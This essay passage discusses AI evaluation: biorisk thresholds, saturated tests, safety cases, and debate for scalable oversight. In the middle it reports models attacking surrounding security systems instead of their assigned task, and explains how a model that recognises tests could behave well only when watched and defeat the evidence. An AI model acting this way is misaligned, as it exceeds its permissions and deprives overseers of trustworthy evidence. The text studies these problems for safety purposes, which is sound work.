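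In a planning exercise, five biologists, each working with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Independent graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and one generalist team outscored a specialist team on every measure. This suggests that AI can make up for much of a generalist's lack of expertise. But the sample was very small, and because every team had AI, the exercise could not measure how much it helped.

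*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably does not meet CB-2, but objects that the verdict depends on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check. It also questions a biological design task on which Anthropic compared models with 57 people. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. The people had up to three hours, while the model had a budget of one million tokens, which the reviewers price at about $50. As with Microsoft's physicians, unequal conditions can distort the comparison, but here they would make the AI look less capable and therefore less dangerous.

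A developer can also change the threshold. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's earlier wording covered models that could significantly help people seeking to make new weapons, while the revised wording covers only models that could replace scarce experts. Soon afterwards, in June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not meet CB-2, but also thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", as *Claude Fable 5* records. Mythos 5 would arguably have met the earlier definition.

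Anthropic restricted access to sensitive biology abilities in Mythos 5 and 5.1 anyway, which reduced the practical effect of this dispute. That restriction is easier to reverse than a public rule would be, so regulators should set the thresholds, or at least require developers who change a threshold's wording to report results under the old wording too.

Thresholds also need tests that remain difficult. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always completed the longest tasks in its limited cyber suite. AISI could no longer have reliably estimated how long a task the models could complete if it had not capped how much text they could process. Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's autonomy tests are also fully saturated, leaving the company to rely on impressions.

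### Safety cases and systems that recognise tests

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. It can combine test results, monitoring and limits on access, so it doesn't depend on any one score. It needs claims precise enough to refute and reviewers who are free to reject them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes an argument of this kind. It has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at concealing their actions, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. The claim about severe hidden misalignment is based on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, analysis of the training process, and tests of the models themselves.

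Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case only if they don't share a flaw. A dangerous model that recognises tests could pass every check by behaving well whenever it is tested. Adding more checks would then help little, just as a second opinion helps little when both hospitals use the same AI. One limitation listed in Anthropic's report is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

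Ordinary safety statistics are also unreliable when a system can recognise tests. If a system causes no harm in 1,000 independent tests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on its rate of harm. But if it recognised 900 of those tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the limit rises to 3%. If it recognised all of them, the tests provide no evidence of how it behaves in use.

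After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set traps to see whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it doesn't by itself show whether the model respects limits or recognised the traps.

Tests that resemble normal work are harder for a model to recognise as tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Evaluators can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but the same article reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions.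 Developers therefore need to keep monitoring systems at work and limit what those systems can do, even after good test results.

### Helping people check work beyond their ability

When people can't judge an answer directly, they may be able to judge an argument about it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no debate.

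The experiment only partly models the problem, because the judges lacked information, not ability. They would have understood the story if they had read it, and the debaters could quote passages from it. A doctor judging a treatment that depends on biology nobody yet understands has no such passages to consult, and the more persuasive side might win even if it is wrong.

Other methods divide a large task into steps that people can check, or use a second AI to look for errors. In Anthropic's weapons tests, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. An AI critic might raise some of those challenges for people who lack the expertise, but if it has the same blind spots as the system it checks, it will miss the same errors. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which could expose gaps in the argument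 but is poor independent evidence that Claude is trustworthy.

Evaluators can test any of these methods by planting known errors and measuring how many of them people catch with and without the method. Somebody must understand the planted errors, so success on this test does not prove that people would catch errors that nobody understands.

### Parity as a minimum

Human parity is still a sensible minimum when a system replaces people who do the job adequately. It prevents a company from making a service worse to save money, and it is easier to demonstrate than a much stricter limit. Suppose surgeons cause one death in 10,000 operations and a regulator wants a robot to cause no more than one in a million. By the rule of three, showing that the robot is at least as safe as surgeons takes 30,000 operations without a death, while the stricter limit takes three million. The regulator could require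 evidence of parity before allowing limited use, then evidence that the robot meets the stricter limit before allowing wider use.

The minimum of human-level performance should apply to each important type of case, because an excellent average can hide a rare complication that the system handles worse than people do. It should not apply where patients would otherwise have no care, since a system somewhat worse than a doctor may still help them.

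Human performance still needs to be measured even when a system is far better than people on average. A hospital has to know which cases its doctors still handle better so that it can send them those cases, and it needs to measure this before the doctors lose practice. Measuring how much a model helps someone build a weapon also requires testing people without the model, using comparable but harmless tasks. If people succeed 20% of the time without the model and 50% of the time with it, the model adds 30 percentage points.
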